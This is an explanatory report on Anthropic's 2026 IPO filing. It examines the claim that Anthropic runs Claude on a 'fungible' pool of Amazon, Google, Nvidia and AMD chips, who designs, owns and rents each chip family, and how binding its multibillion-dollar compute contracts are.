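# Anthropic's use of chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as described in its IPO filing

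## What the filing says about chips

Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude language models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its IPO filing, the company said it has a "multi-chip compute architecture" that spans Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), and GPUs (graphics processing units) from Nvidia and AMD. It manages these chips as a "single, fungible pool". Rijo (2026) quoted both phrases in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* on 26 October, the day the filing became public.

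Things are fungible when any unit can replace any other, as with dollar bills. For chips, this would mean that a job can run on any part of the pool without significant loss. That is a substantial claim if Anthropic means it literally, because the four chip families come from different designers and need different software.

The filing's description of managing chips as a fungible pool may refer to how Anthropic schedules work, rather than to hardware that is interchangeable. The phrase continues "from multiple strategic partners", so Anthropic might chiefly mean that it pools capacity across the companies it rents from. In a joint announcement with AMD in July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, said that variety "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware". That is hard to reconcile with full interchangeability, because it implies that some hardware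 suits a given workload better than other hardware does. The most plausible reading is that many jobs can run on several kinds of chip but run better on some of them. That ability is still useful, but it is a weaker claim than "fungible" suggests.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built an "orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips at which provider. According to Forlini, this keeps costs down and reduces dependence on any one supplier. Forlini's wording is a paraphrase, so it does not reliably show exactly how much Anthropic promised. When Anthropic (2026) announced a chip deal in April, it said its mix of chips gave better performance and greater resilience for customers.

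*Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026) treats the pooled-chip strategy as a signal to the whole industry. The reasoning is presumably that a customer who can move work to other chips can refuse a high price. But this gives the customer leverage only if the work can be moved and moving it costs less than the customer hopes to save.

### The basic terms

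An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to multiply and add large grids of numbers, called matrices, which is nearly all the work of a language model. The model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, the chips adjust the parameters repeatedly to improve the model's output. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests.

Training and inference strain the hardware differently. A large training run ties many thousands of chips together for weeks, so the connections between chips matter a great deal. Inference consists of many separate requests, which a company can more easily spread over different sites. An interchangeable pool of chips is therefore more plausible for inference than for a single training run. The distinction matters for Anthropic because serving customers takes the smaller part of its compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO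 filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers.

Language models read and write text in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. Developers usually charge customers by the token, and the cost of producing a token is the natural way to compare two chips that serve the same model. Purchase price alone is a poor basis for comparison, since a more expensive chip can cost less per token if it produces tokens fast enough.

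Most AI companies rent many of their chips from compute providers, which run data centres full of chips. The biggest are the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Providers don't always design the chips they rent out. For example, Forlini reported that Anthropic also rents Nvidia GPU capacity from SpaceX.

Nvidia and AMD sell general GPUs, chips first developed for computer graphics that turned out to suit AI. Any company with the money can buy them, and many providers rent them out. Amazon designed Trainium, and Google designed the TPU, for their own data centres. Converge Digest makes the same distinction between "merchant" GPUs and custom cloud silicon in a survey of Anthropic's infrastructure. Fortune (2025) described the cloud companies' motive as hedging against Nvidia's dominance. A developer whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs can take it to many providers, while one that has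 tuned its software for Trainium depends mostly on Amazon.

Companies now measure large chip purchases in gigawatts, the electrical power that the chips and their data centre can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. When Anthropic announced an expansion of its work with Google in October 2025, it cited up to one million TPUs and well over a gigawatt coming online in 2026. If both figures describe the same chips, each chip accounts for somewhat more than a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking.

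A gigawatt measures electrical power, and the amount of computing it supports varies by chip. Fortune reported that Amazon promised a fourfold gain in energy efficiency for its Trainium3 servers over the previous generation. If so, a gigawatt of the new chips would do about four times as much computing as a gigawatt of the old ones. Comparisons between chips from different vendors are even less precise. Adding up the gigawatts in Anthropic's announcements therefore gives only a rough idea of scale.

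### From three families to four

In its October 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it used "three chip platforms": TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. It called Amazon its primary training partner and cloud provider. It named the same three platforms on 6 April 2026, when it announced several gigawatts of further TPU capacity with Google and the chip company Broadcom.

AMD joined Anthropic's publicly known chip suppliers on 22 July 2026, when the two companies announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's coming MI450 series, with deployment of the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. They also briefly mentioned Anthropic's "existing use" of the MI355X, an AMD chip already on the market. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* called this the first official confirmation that Claude already ran on AMD hardware.

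A few days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, the research firm SemiAnalysis had found a configuration file in the public code repository of a senior director at AMD. The file listed Anthropic as a customer and gave it the maximum priority score, the same score as buyers as large as Meta.

AMD and Anthropic had already disclosed Anthropic's use of AMD chips, the fourth family, in July, and the October filing put it into a legal document. The July announcement did not include the number of chips in use, a starting date, or the tasks the MI355X handles, so the existing use could be a sizeable production fleet or something closer to a trial. The 2 gigawatts are future capacity, and "up to" makes that figure a maximum.

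Anthropic's count of four also depends on counting families of chip design. Tom's Hardware, writing about the same deal, called AMD "roughly the sixth distinct silicon source" for Claude, which is closer to a count of supply routes. Its list included Broadcom's supply of TPUs and the Nvidia chips rented from SpaceX.

### How much weight the document can bear

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Most companies use Form S-1, so people call the document an S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its finances for investors. Contracts and other papers are attached as exhibits.

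The SEC checks whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the agency has not approved the shares or judged the accuracy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

The threat of lawsuits discourages false or misleading statements in the filing. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The buyers do not have to prove that anybody meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

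A forecast about chips exposes Anthropic to more legal risk in an S-1 than a similar forecast exposed AMD to in its July press release. AMD ended that release by invoking the "safe harbor" of a 1995 statute, which protects companies that make forecasts and attach suitable warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection.

Some statements in the filing are more reliable than others. The statement that Claude runs on AMD's GPUs is a factual claim, and a court could establish whether it was true. "Fungible" is a characterisation, and American courts often dismiss legal claims over language they consider too vague for an investor to rely on. The list of four chip families therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, but the word "fungible" deserves less and needs support from engineering evidence.

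In the risk factors section, the company must describe what could make the shares a bad investment. This section ran to at least 80 pages in Anthropic's June draft, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). Some of the risks apply to any company in the field, such as one quoted in *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026), that Anthropic's success depends on continuing to develop the most capable models. Others are more specific. In November, for example, Anthropic added a warning that some of its compute providers depend on outside financing to buy their chips.

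Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company, which is harder to sue over a problem it has warned about. A risk factor is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the problem. The description of the business is slanted toward the positive, because its purpose is to sell shares. The claim about using chips from four companies seems to be part of that sales case, and readers can look for its limits in the warnings about suppliers.

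### Drafts, blanks and black bars

Anthropic confidentially submitted the first draft of its filing on Monday, 1 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Confidential submission lets the SEC's staff comment on a draft before competitors and journalists can read it. In a notice that day, Anthropic said it had not set the number of shares or their price.

The June draft stayed secret for about four months, until Reuters and the *Financial Times* published details of it on 28 September. On 21 October, Li (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab*, described a draft that included revenue for the whole first half of the year, so it must have been a later version. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. A company that first files confidentially must publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it presents the offering to investors.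 According to Equity Insider's *An AI Developer Starts Its IPO Roadshow* (2026), Anthropic's roadshow began on 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing.

The October version was a preliminary prospectus, with a warning on its cover that the contents were incomplete and might change. The price range was blank, which is normal because a company and its banks settle the price late, when they have a sense of demand. US rules let them circulate a prospectus without it. A table for calculating the SEC's fee listed the offering at $1 billion, but that figure was a placeholder.

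The first filing did not include third-quarter results. The quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic could not have prepared full statements to the required standard in that time. He expected them in an amendment, and they came on 2 November. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, compared that amendment with the first filing and found third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million. The price range was still blank. By 17 November, Anthropic had added it in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

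The filing has many versions, so a figure cited from "the S-1" needs a date. Press reports put planned spending on compute at $518 billion in the June draft. Cape Fear Advisors found about $895.4 billion of commitments in the 2 November amendment, though that figure may be based on a wider definition. The liability rules apply to the text as it stood when the SEC declared the registration statement effective, so a court would judge the later wording.

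Large parts of the commercial contracts among the filing's 33 exhibits are redacted, as Rijo (2026) showed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. SEC rules let a company withhold contract terms that are not material and that it treats as private or confidential. Among other terms, Anthropic withheld the prices per pod (a large block of connected chips). Publishing them would let vendors use their rivals' prices in negotiations, but they would also be the most useful information for an outsider testing whether the mix of chips saves money.

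### What the claim leaves open

A list of four names does not show how many independent sources of chips Anthropic has. Some of the vendors also rent out the finished capacity, and other companies stand between a chip's designer and its user, so the count depends on who is considered a vendor. The list also doesn't show how much of the work each chip family does. AMD's share could be a quarter or one per cent, and the list would still be accurate. Chips already running Claude should also be counted separately from chips due in 2027.

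How interchangeable the chips are depends on whether Anthropic can move a job from one family to another quickly and without much loss of speed, and on whether Claude gives the same answers afterward. The saving is uncertain because supporting four kinds of chip takes engineers and time, and the company has to recover that expense through cheaper tokens or better terms from its vendors. Independence is harder to define. Anthropic could be free to leave any one vendor and still be exposed to a shortage that affects all four, or to suppliers that, as Forlini noted of Amazon and Google, hold stakes in the company while competing with it.

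## Who designs, owns and rents out the four kinds of chip

Whether Anthropic has four chip vendors depends on the definition of a vendor, because different companies can design the chips, own the finished machines, run the data centres that house them and bill Anthropic. Amazon does all four for Trainium. On the public evidence, Nvidia designs the GPUs that Anthropic uses and other companies do the rest.

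Anthropic's count of four vendors is correct if "vendor" means the company that designs a chip family and puts its name on it. If it means any company that bills Anthropic for the chips, Nvidia probably doesn't count, and at least half a dozen other companies do.

| Chips and route | Designs the chip | Owns the machines | Runs the data centre | Bills Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium, from Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
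| TPUs, from Google's cloud | Google, with Broadcom | Google | Google | Google |
| TPUs, through Broadcom and Anthropic Direct | Google, with Broadcom | Broadcom or another lessor; in some cases perhaps Anthropic | Fluidstack or another operator | The lessor for the chips, the operator for the site |
| Nvidia GPUs, from Azure | Nvidia | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Nvidia GPUs, from SpaceX | Nvidia | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
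| Nvidia GPUs, from Nscale and similar firms | Nvidia | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| AMD GPUs | AMD | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The table simplifies ownership. Lenders often have a claim on the machines, and even the largest cloud companies lease some of their buildings.

### Trainium: one company in every role

Amazon designs Trainium at Annapurna Labs, its chip subsidiary, and rents it out through its cloud business, AWS. Amazon has worked with Anthropic since 2023 and has been its primary partner since late 2024.

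The relationship centres on Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips in Indiana. A cluster is a set of machines wired together closely enough to work on one job. Amazon said it had nearly half a million chips and that no AI cluster in the world was larger when it launched. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips in total for training and inference.

On 20 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, tied to a ten-year spending commitment. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option on later generations, and Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors. Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 and gave no dates for the rest. Some of the capacity is for inference in Asia and Europe.

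Anthropic also influences Trainium's design. Amazon said that engineers from the two companies talked almost every day, about topics from low-level tuning to the architecture of future chips. Amazon is still the designer, since it decides what to build and sells the result to other customers. But a chip that Anthropic's workloads helped shape should suit Claude unusually well, which makes Trainium more attractive to Anthropic and probably harder to switch away from.

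### TPUs: Google's design, with Broadcom in the middle

Google designs the TPU together with Broadcom, an American chip company that helps other firms turn their designs into working chips. Broadcom disclosed in April 2026 that it would "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs for Google. It also agreed to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks through as late as 2031. (A rack is a cabinet of connected machines, and AI companies increasingly buy chips by the rack.)

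Anthropic can rent TPUs from Google's cloud, and the October 2025 announcement of up to a million chips was an expansion of its work with Google Cloud. It also orders TPU racks from Broadcom. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) traced the Broadcom orders to September 2025, when the company's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that an unnamed customer had ordered $10 billion of TPU racks. In December he identified the customer as Anthropic and disclosed a further $11 billion order.

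It's unclear how much these orders overlap with the million chips in the October announcement, but the timing suggests a lot, so adding the two would probably count many chips twice. The Next Web put the TPU supply for 2026 at 1 gigawatt, which roughly matches Anthropic's own figure.

The April 2026 agreement starts in 2027, with most of the capacity in the United States. Anthropic (2026) gave its size only as "multiple gigawatts", but Broadcom said in a notice to the SEC that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts "through Broadcom". Broadcom described this as part of the capacity Anthropic had committed to, so the whole TPU commitment is larger, though neither company said by how much.

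### Nvidia: one designer, many landlords

More companies provide Anthropic with Nvidia chips than with any other kind. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that included up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia GPU capacity, hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

SpaceX became a second source of Nvidia GPUs for Anthropic in May 2026. The GPUs are at Colossus 1, a site in Memphis built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI before SpaceX absorbed the company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted that the contract, reported at $1.25 billion a month, first became public in SpaceX's filing rather than Anthropic's. Forlini reported that Anthropic kept adding to the arrangement until October, and Cape Fear Advisors found two separate SpaceX agreements in the amended filing. SpaceX owns these GPUs and trains its own models, so Anthropic is renting from a direct competitor.

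Several smaller providers build sites around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI systems. Anthropic's largest deal of this kind with a published size is with Nscale, a data centre builder. It covers 460 megawatts in the first building of a planned campus in West Virginia, due in late 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*. Nscale filed for its own IPO soon after the deal, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*. Forkast described a six-year deal with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of hydro-powered capacity in Norway.

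The Azure, Nscale and Volta Infra deals together come to about 1.6 gigawatts:

- Azure: up to 1,000 megawatts
- Nscale: 460 megawatts
- Volta Infra: 133 megawatts

The true total is higher, because this leaves out SpaceX and providers whose capacity is not public.

The prospectus omits some of these providers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, November 2026) compared it with the 2026 SEC filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts, and identified eighteen business ties. Anthropic and the other company name each other in only four of these, the ties with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Akamai, a company best known for delivering web content, disclosed a seven-year agreement with Anthropic that the prospectus doesn't mention. Neither side's formal filings mention Anthropic's tie with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs on a large scale. That tie appears only in CoreWeave's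 press releases and an investor presentation.

This pattern affects the count of compute providers more than the count of chip vendors. Anthropic can leave a small provider out of its S-1 and still list the chip families correctly, but outsiders can't tell from the filing how many companies supply it with compute.

### AMD: a large order with few details

Under the July 2026 agreement with AMD, Anthropic will deploy complete racks of AMD's Helios system. According to AMD, Helios combines MI455X GPUs, the MI450-series chip in the deal, with AMD central processors, networking and software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported that each rack has 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the chip. That is about 430 gigabytes per GPU, and about 50% more per rack than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. More memory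 is attractive for inference because it has to hold a large model along with the text of every conversation in progress.

AMD and Anthropic didn't say who will own the racks or whose data centres will house them. SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic would "purchase" the GPUs, but AMD said "deploy", which could mean buying, leasing or renting through a cloud. It is also unclear who owns and houses the MI355X chips that Anthropic already uses.

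If the order is filled, AMD could become a supplier on Nvidia's scale within a couple of years, though SpaceX's GPUs and the undisclosed deals might keep Nvidia well ahead. The order's maximum of 2 gigawatts is more than the 1.6 gigawatts from the Azure, Nscale and Volta Infra deals combined. The first gigawatt should start arriving in the first half of 2027, before Nscale's building opens.

### Anthropic Direct

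In an ordinary cloud contract, Amazon or Google provides the building, power, machines and staff together. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic instead makes one set of agreements for data centres and another for the chips inside them.

Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, then manage the sites, Forlini reported. Anthropic leases the chips and has them installed in facilities that operators run for it alone. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the approach: "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments".

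The order makes sense because getting a grid connection can take years, while a chip loses much of its value within a few. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Its equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and data centre arrangements run for twenty, so one site could house four successive generations of chips.

A campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana, shows how many companies this can involve. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, described the arrangement:

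- Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centres, is building the site.
- Fluidstack, a company that runs AI data centres, will lease and operate it.
- Anthropic will supply the chips, which are Google's TPUs.

Computing should begin there in the second quarter of 2027. The campus will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute, with the remaining quarter or so presumably going to cooling and other overheads. Announced gigawatt figures are even less precise as a result, since companies rarely say whether they mean total power drawn or usable compute.

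In November 2025, Anthropic pledged $50 billion for American computing infrastructure, initially with Fluidstack at sites in Texas and New York. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* summarised a report in The Information that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary data centre leases by June 2026. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Its owners are GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, and funds that Macquarie manages. Global Data Center Hub found in the S-1 that Anthropic's first such facility had opened in 2026.

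Who owns the chips in these buildings is less clear. The S-1 describes leasing, and Augment mentioned a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Parekh wrote that Anthropic was starting to buy TPUs outright. Both could be true, but leasing clearly dominated through mid-2026. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Parekh estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs more than $50 billion to build and equip, and at that rate $482 million would pay for less than 10 megawatts.

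"Direct" is therefore a slightly misleading name. Anthropic cuts out the big cloud company and its profit margin, but adds a developer, an operator and a chip lessor. It also gains the right to decide what goes into the building. Global Data Center Hub argued that a building leased now can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. That seems right at the planning stage but less so later, because racks from different vendors need different cooling and power equipment, and refitting a finished hall is slow and expensive.

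In the known examples, Anthropic Direct also makes Anthropic only somewhat more independent. The Louisiana site uses TPUs, and Broadcom's equipment leases presumably cover TPUs as well. Moving TPUs from Google's buildings to Fluidstack's makes Anthropic less dependent on Google as a landlord, but it still depends just as much on Google's chip design.

### Hard cases for the count of four

Broadcom is the strongest candidate for a fifth vendor. It helps design the TPU, supplies it in racks, leases equipment to Anthropic and, as Rijo reported, is lending Anthropic money to pay the rent. Broadcom has a larger role than Google in some of these deals.

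In September, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimated that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips would peak in 2027, and that the share of custom chips from Broadcom would pass 70 per cent by the end of the decade.

That estimate suggests 22V Research expects either many more orders or much smaller deliveries from the other vendors than their maximum. If Amazon delivers its full 5 gigawatts, AMD its 2 and the three Nvidia deals their 1.6, and all of it is still running in 2030, Anthropic would need a fleet of about 29 gigawatts for those 8.6 to be less than 30 per cent of the total. Parekh put everything Anthropic had committed to rent or lease by October 2026 at about 15 gigawatts.

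Broadcom isn't a fifth vendor if vendors are counted by chip design, because the TPUs it supplies belong to the same family as those in Google's cloud and run the same software. Counting it separately from Google would count the same chip twice. It would also make it hard to exclude firms such as Marvell, which Amazon has reportedly used to help develop Trainium. Anthropic does, however, need both Google and Broadcom for its TPUs, and a dispute with either could interrupt the supply.

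Microsoft is one of Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers, but the capacity it is known to provide runs on Nvidia's chips, so it is a compute provider rather than a chip vendor. Microsoft also designs its own AI chip, Maia, which is not among the four families in the filing. It would become a fifth vendor if Anthropic ran Claude on Maia. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft is also installing AMD's Helios racks in Azure, so it could one day rent AMD chips to Anthropic too, which wouldn't change the number of vendors.

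Anthropic may add two chips that were not in the October list. It is reportedly designing its own AI chip, with Samsung as a partner, and has reportedly placed an order with Fractile, a British start-up that designs chips for inference. Fractile would become a fifth vendor once its chips were running Claude. Until then, the order is another promise of future capacity, and a riskier one than most because a start-up has no record of delivering chips in large numbers.

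Anthropic's own chip would add a fifth family without adding another outside vendor. Anthropic would control the design and might gain a stronger position in negotiations with Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It would still depend on other companies to manufacture the chip, and would have to bear the cost itself if the design failed.

### How unusual the mix is

Other large AI companies also buy from several designers. SiliconANGLE said they do this to avoid supply bottlenecks, which all of them face. The fairest way to compare the companies is to count every designer whose chips each one uses or has ordered, including the company itself if it designs chips.

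By that standard, OpenAI has at least as varied a mix as Anthropic, with chips used or planned from five designers, including OpenAI itself. It has long relied on Nvidia. In October 2025, AMD (2025) announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt of MI450 chips in the second half of 2026. The same month, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI is designing. In early 2026, OpenAI added 750 megawatts from Cerebras, an American maker of unusually large AI chips, and about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium.

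Meta has arranged to use about four kinds of chip. It uses Nvidia's GPUs and its own MTIA chips, and it reportedly agreed in early 2026 to rent TPUs from Google. Its agreement with AMD covers up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs, starting with one that AMD is adapting to Meta's workloads. Anthropic's AMD order is a third the size of Meta's or OpenAI's and starts later, so Anthropic is probably not AMD's most important customer.

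Google trains and runs its Gemini models mainly on its own TPUs, and it buys Nvidia's GPUs largely to rent to cloud customers. A strict count of the kinds of chip used for Gemini might be as low as one.

Using four vendors is therefore fairly normal for a company of Anthropic's size without a mature chip of its own. Anthropic's mix is more unusual, because its largest announced commitments are for Trainium and TPUs, while OpenAI and Meta built their businesses mostly on Nvidia's GPUs and added alternatives later.

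## Chips in use, chips on order and how binding the contracts are

Anthropic's statement that it runs Claude on four kinds of chip is about hardware at work today. Most of the money in its chip contracts is for later years, and some contracts are much harder to leave than others. Five things are easy to confuse:

- Chips running now, which already train Claude or answer requests.
- Minimum-spend commitments, under which Anthropic pays an agreed sum even if it uses less capacity than that sum would buy.
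- Contracts cancellable on notice, which cost money only until one side ends them.
- "Up to" ceilings, which give the most Anthropic might buy and promise nothing about the least.
- Future deliveries whose price is still an estimate, or which depend on conditions that nobody has met yet.

The table lists each agreement under the description that fits it best. The terms of the largest contracts come from the prospectus, as reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). SpaceXAI is the SpaceX subsidiary that rents GPUs to Anthropic.

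| Agreement | Chips | Kind | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, existing use | AMD | Running now | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon | Trainium | Minimum spend | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google Cloud | TPU | Minimum spend | At least $121.3 billion ($114.5 billion in the October filing) | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | Minimum spend | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
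| Broadcom equipment leases | TPU | Minimum spend, as rent | $161.2 billion or $125.2 billion | Five years |
| Akamai | Unclear | Probably minimum spend | $11.6 billion | Seven years |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Cancellable on notice | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 |
| AMD MI450 order | AMD | Ceiling | Up to 2 gigawatts, no published price | From the first half of 2027 |
| Further TPU capacity | TPU | Future delivery, estimated | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 |
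| Nscale and Lambda | Nvidia | Future delivery, conditional | About $85 billion together | Nscale from late 2027 |
| Volta Infra | Nvidia | Future delivery | Not public | Six years |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia | Unclear | Reported $6.8 billion | Several years |

Some of the chips under the Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI contracts are already running. AMD has a separate row for existing use because Anthropic has ordered a different model from the one it uses today.

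### The three cloud minimums

Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft their contractual minimums "regardless of actual usage", a phrase Zinner quoted from the prospectus. If it buys less than the minimum from Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference, called a true-up. For example, if Anthropic bought only $100 billion of capacity from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

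Anthropic can end any of these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so it can't leave just because demand for Claude falls. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the Google minimum rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment of 2 November. Anthropic and Google had kept amending the contract through October.

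Spread evenly over their terms, the minimums come to about $34 billion a year, according to Sean: $16.5 billion for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate. The minimums would therefore be nearly as large as its current compute spending, but they will constrain Anthropic less if that spending keeps growing.

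These contracts reduce the value of being able to move work between chips. Suppose a job would cost Anthropic less to run on AMD's GPUs than on Trainium. If moving it took Anthropic below Amazon's minimum, Anthropic would pay AMD for the new capacity and still owe Amazon for the old. The contracts therefore fix part of the "fungible" pool, even if the software can move the work. It makes sense for Anthropic to fill the committed chips first and choose between chips only for the remaining work.

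### What Anthropic owes SpaceXAI

The most Anthropic could pay under the SpaceXAI contracts exceeds its minimum commitment to Amazon, but it can leave the contracts within months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how the terms changed. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short term.

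By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, payable once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. There are now two agreements, with initial non-cancellable periods ending in January and March 2027. After those periods, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The maximum total is $120.5 billion, which Anthropic would pay if neither side cancelled.

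The least Anthropic could owe from December onward depends on how the monthly fee divides between the two agreements, which isn't public. Assume that the full fee starts on 1 December and that Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that one agreement could then end by early April and the other by the end of May. That gives two limits:

- If nearly all the money is in the agreement that ends in April, Anthropic owes four months of fees, or $12.4 billion.
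- If nearly all of it is in the agreement that ends in May, Anthropic owes six months, or $18.6 billion.

If the non-cancellable periods last until the end of January and March rather than the beginning, each figure rises by about a month's fee. The minimum from December is therefore between about $12 billion and $22 billion, though late delivery would reduce it.

The $120.5 billion ceiling appears to count from May, so the minimum compared with it should also include what Anthropic has already paid. SpaceX reported about $5.0 billion of third-quarter revenue from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. With reduced fees in May and June and a rising fee in October and November, Anthropic had probably paid $8 billion to $14 billion by the end of November. That puts the minimum for the whole arrangement at roughly $21 billion to $35 billion, or 17 to 29 per cent of the ceiling.

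Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, says Anthropic pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. This widely quoted figure is misleading because it adds the minimum payments to the three cloud providers to the maximum payment to SpaceXAI. The firm commitment was $269.4 billion to the three cloud providers, according to the October filing, plus whatever Anthropic can't avoid paying SpaceXAI.

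SpaceX can also use the exit clause, so Anthropic could lose a very large block of Nvidia GPUs on three months' notice in 2027, before much of its conditional capacity arrives. SpaceX told the SEC's staff in June that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

### The two Broadcom figures

Accounts of the October filing give different figures for Anthropic's leases of TPU racks through Broadcom. Rijo reported $161.2 billion of equipment leases, while Forlini reported $125.2 billion of rent over five years, "excluding interest".

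The wording suggests that the difference between the two figures is interest. Five equal annual payments totalling $161.2 billion would repay $125.2 billion at an interest rate of about 9 per cent, or a little over 10 per cent if the payments were monthly. Those rates are high but believable. Lenders without Broadcom's backing accepted 8.5 per cent in an earlier Anthropic chip financing, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the AI research group Epoch AI.

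A difference in scope better fits the $36.0 billion gap between $125.2 billion and $161.2 billion. That earlier financing, which involved $34.5 billion of debt, was for a separate five-year lease of more than a gigawatt of TPUs. This is presumably the same lease that Augment put at about $36 billion, which matches the gap. The interest rate is weaker evidence, because any gap between about $20 billion and $44 billion would have implied a plausible rate of 5 to 11 per cent.

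So the larger figure probably covers two sets of leases and the smaller one only the newer set. This isn't certain without the lease schedule, and it affects the chip count. The $36 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of additional TPUs if it is a second lease, but for none if it is interest.

### Capacity that may not arrive

In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported total commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of that is for agreements that still depend on conditions or that at least one party already has a right to terminate. The conditions include suppliers getting the money, buildings or regulatory approvals they need.

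Cape Fear Advisors found in the amendment that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. It also found that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility.

Almost none of this conditional money is due soon. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year after 30 September 2026, of which only $4.3 billion fell under the conditional agreements.

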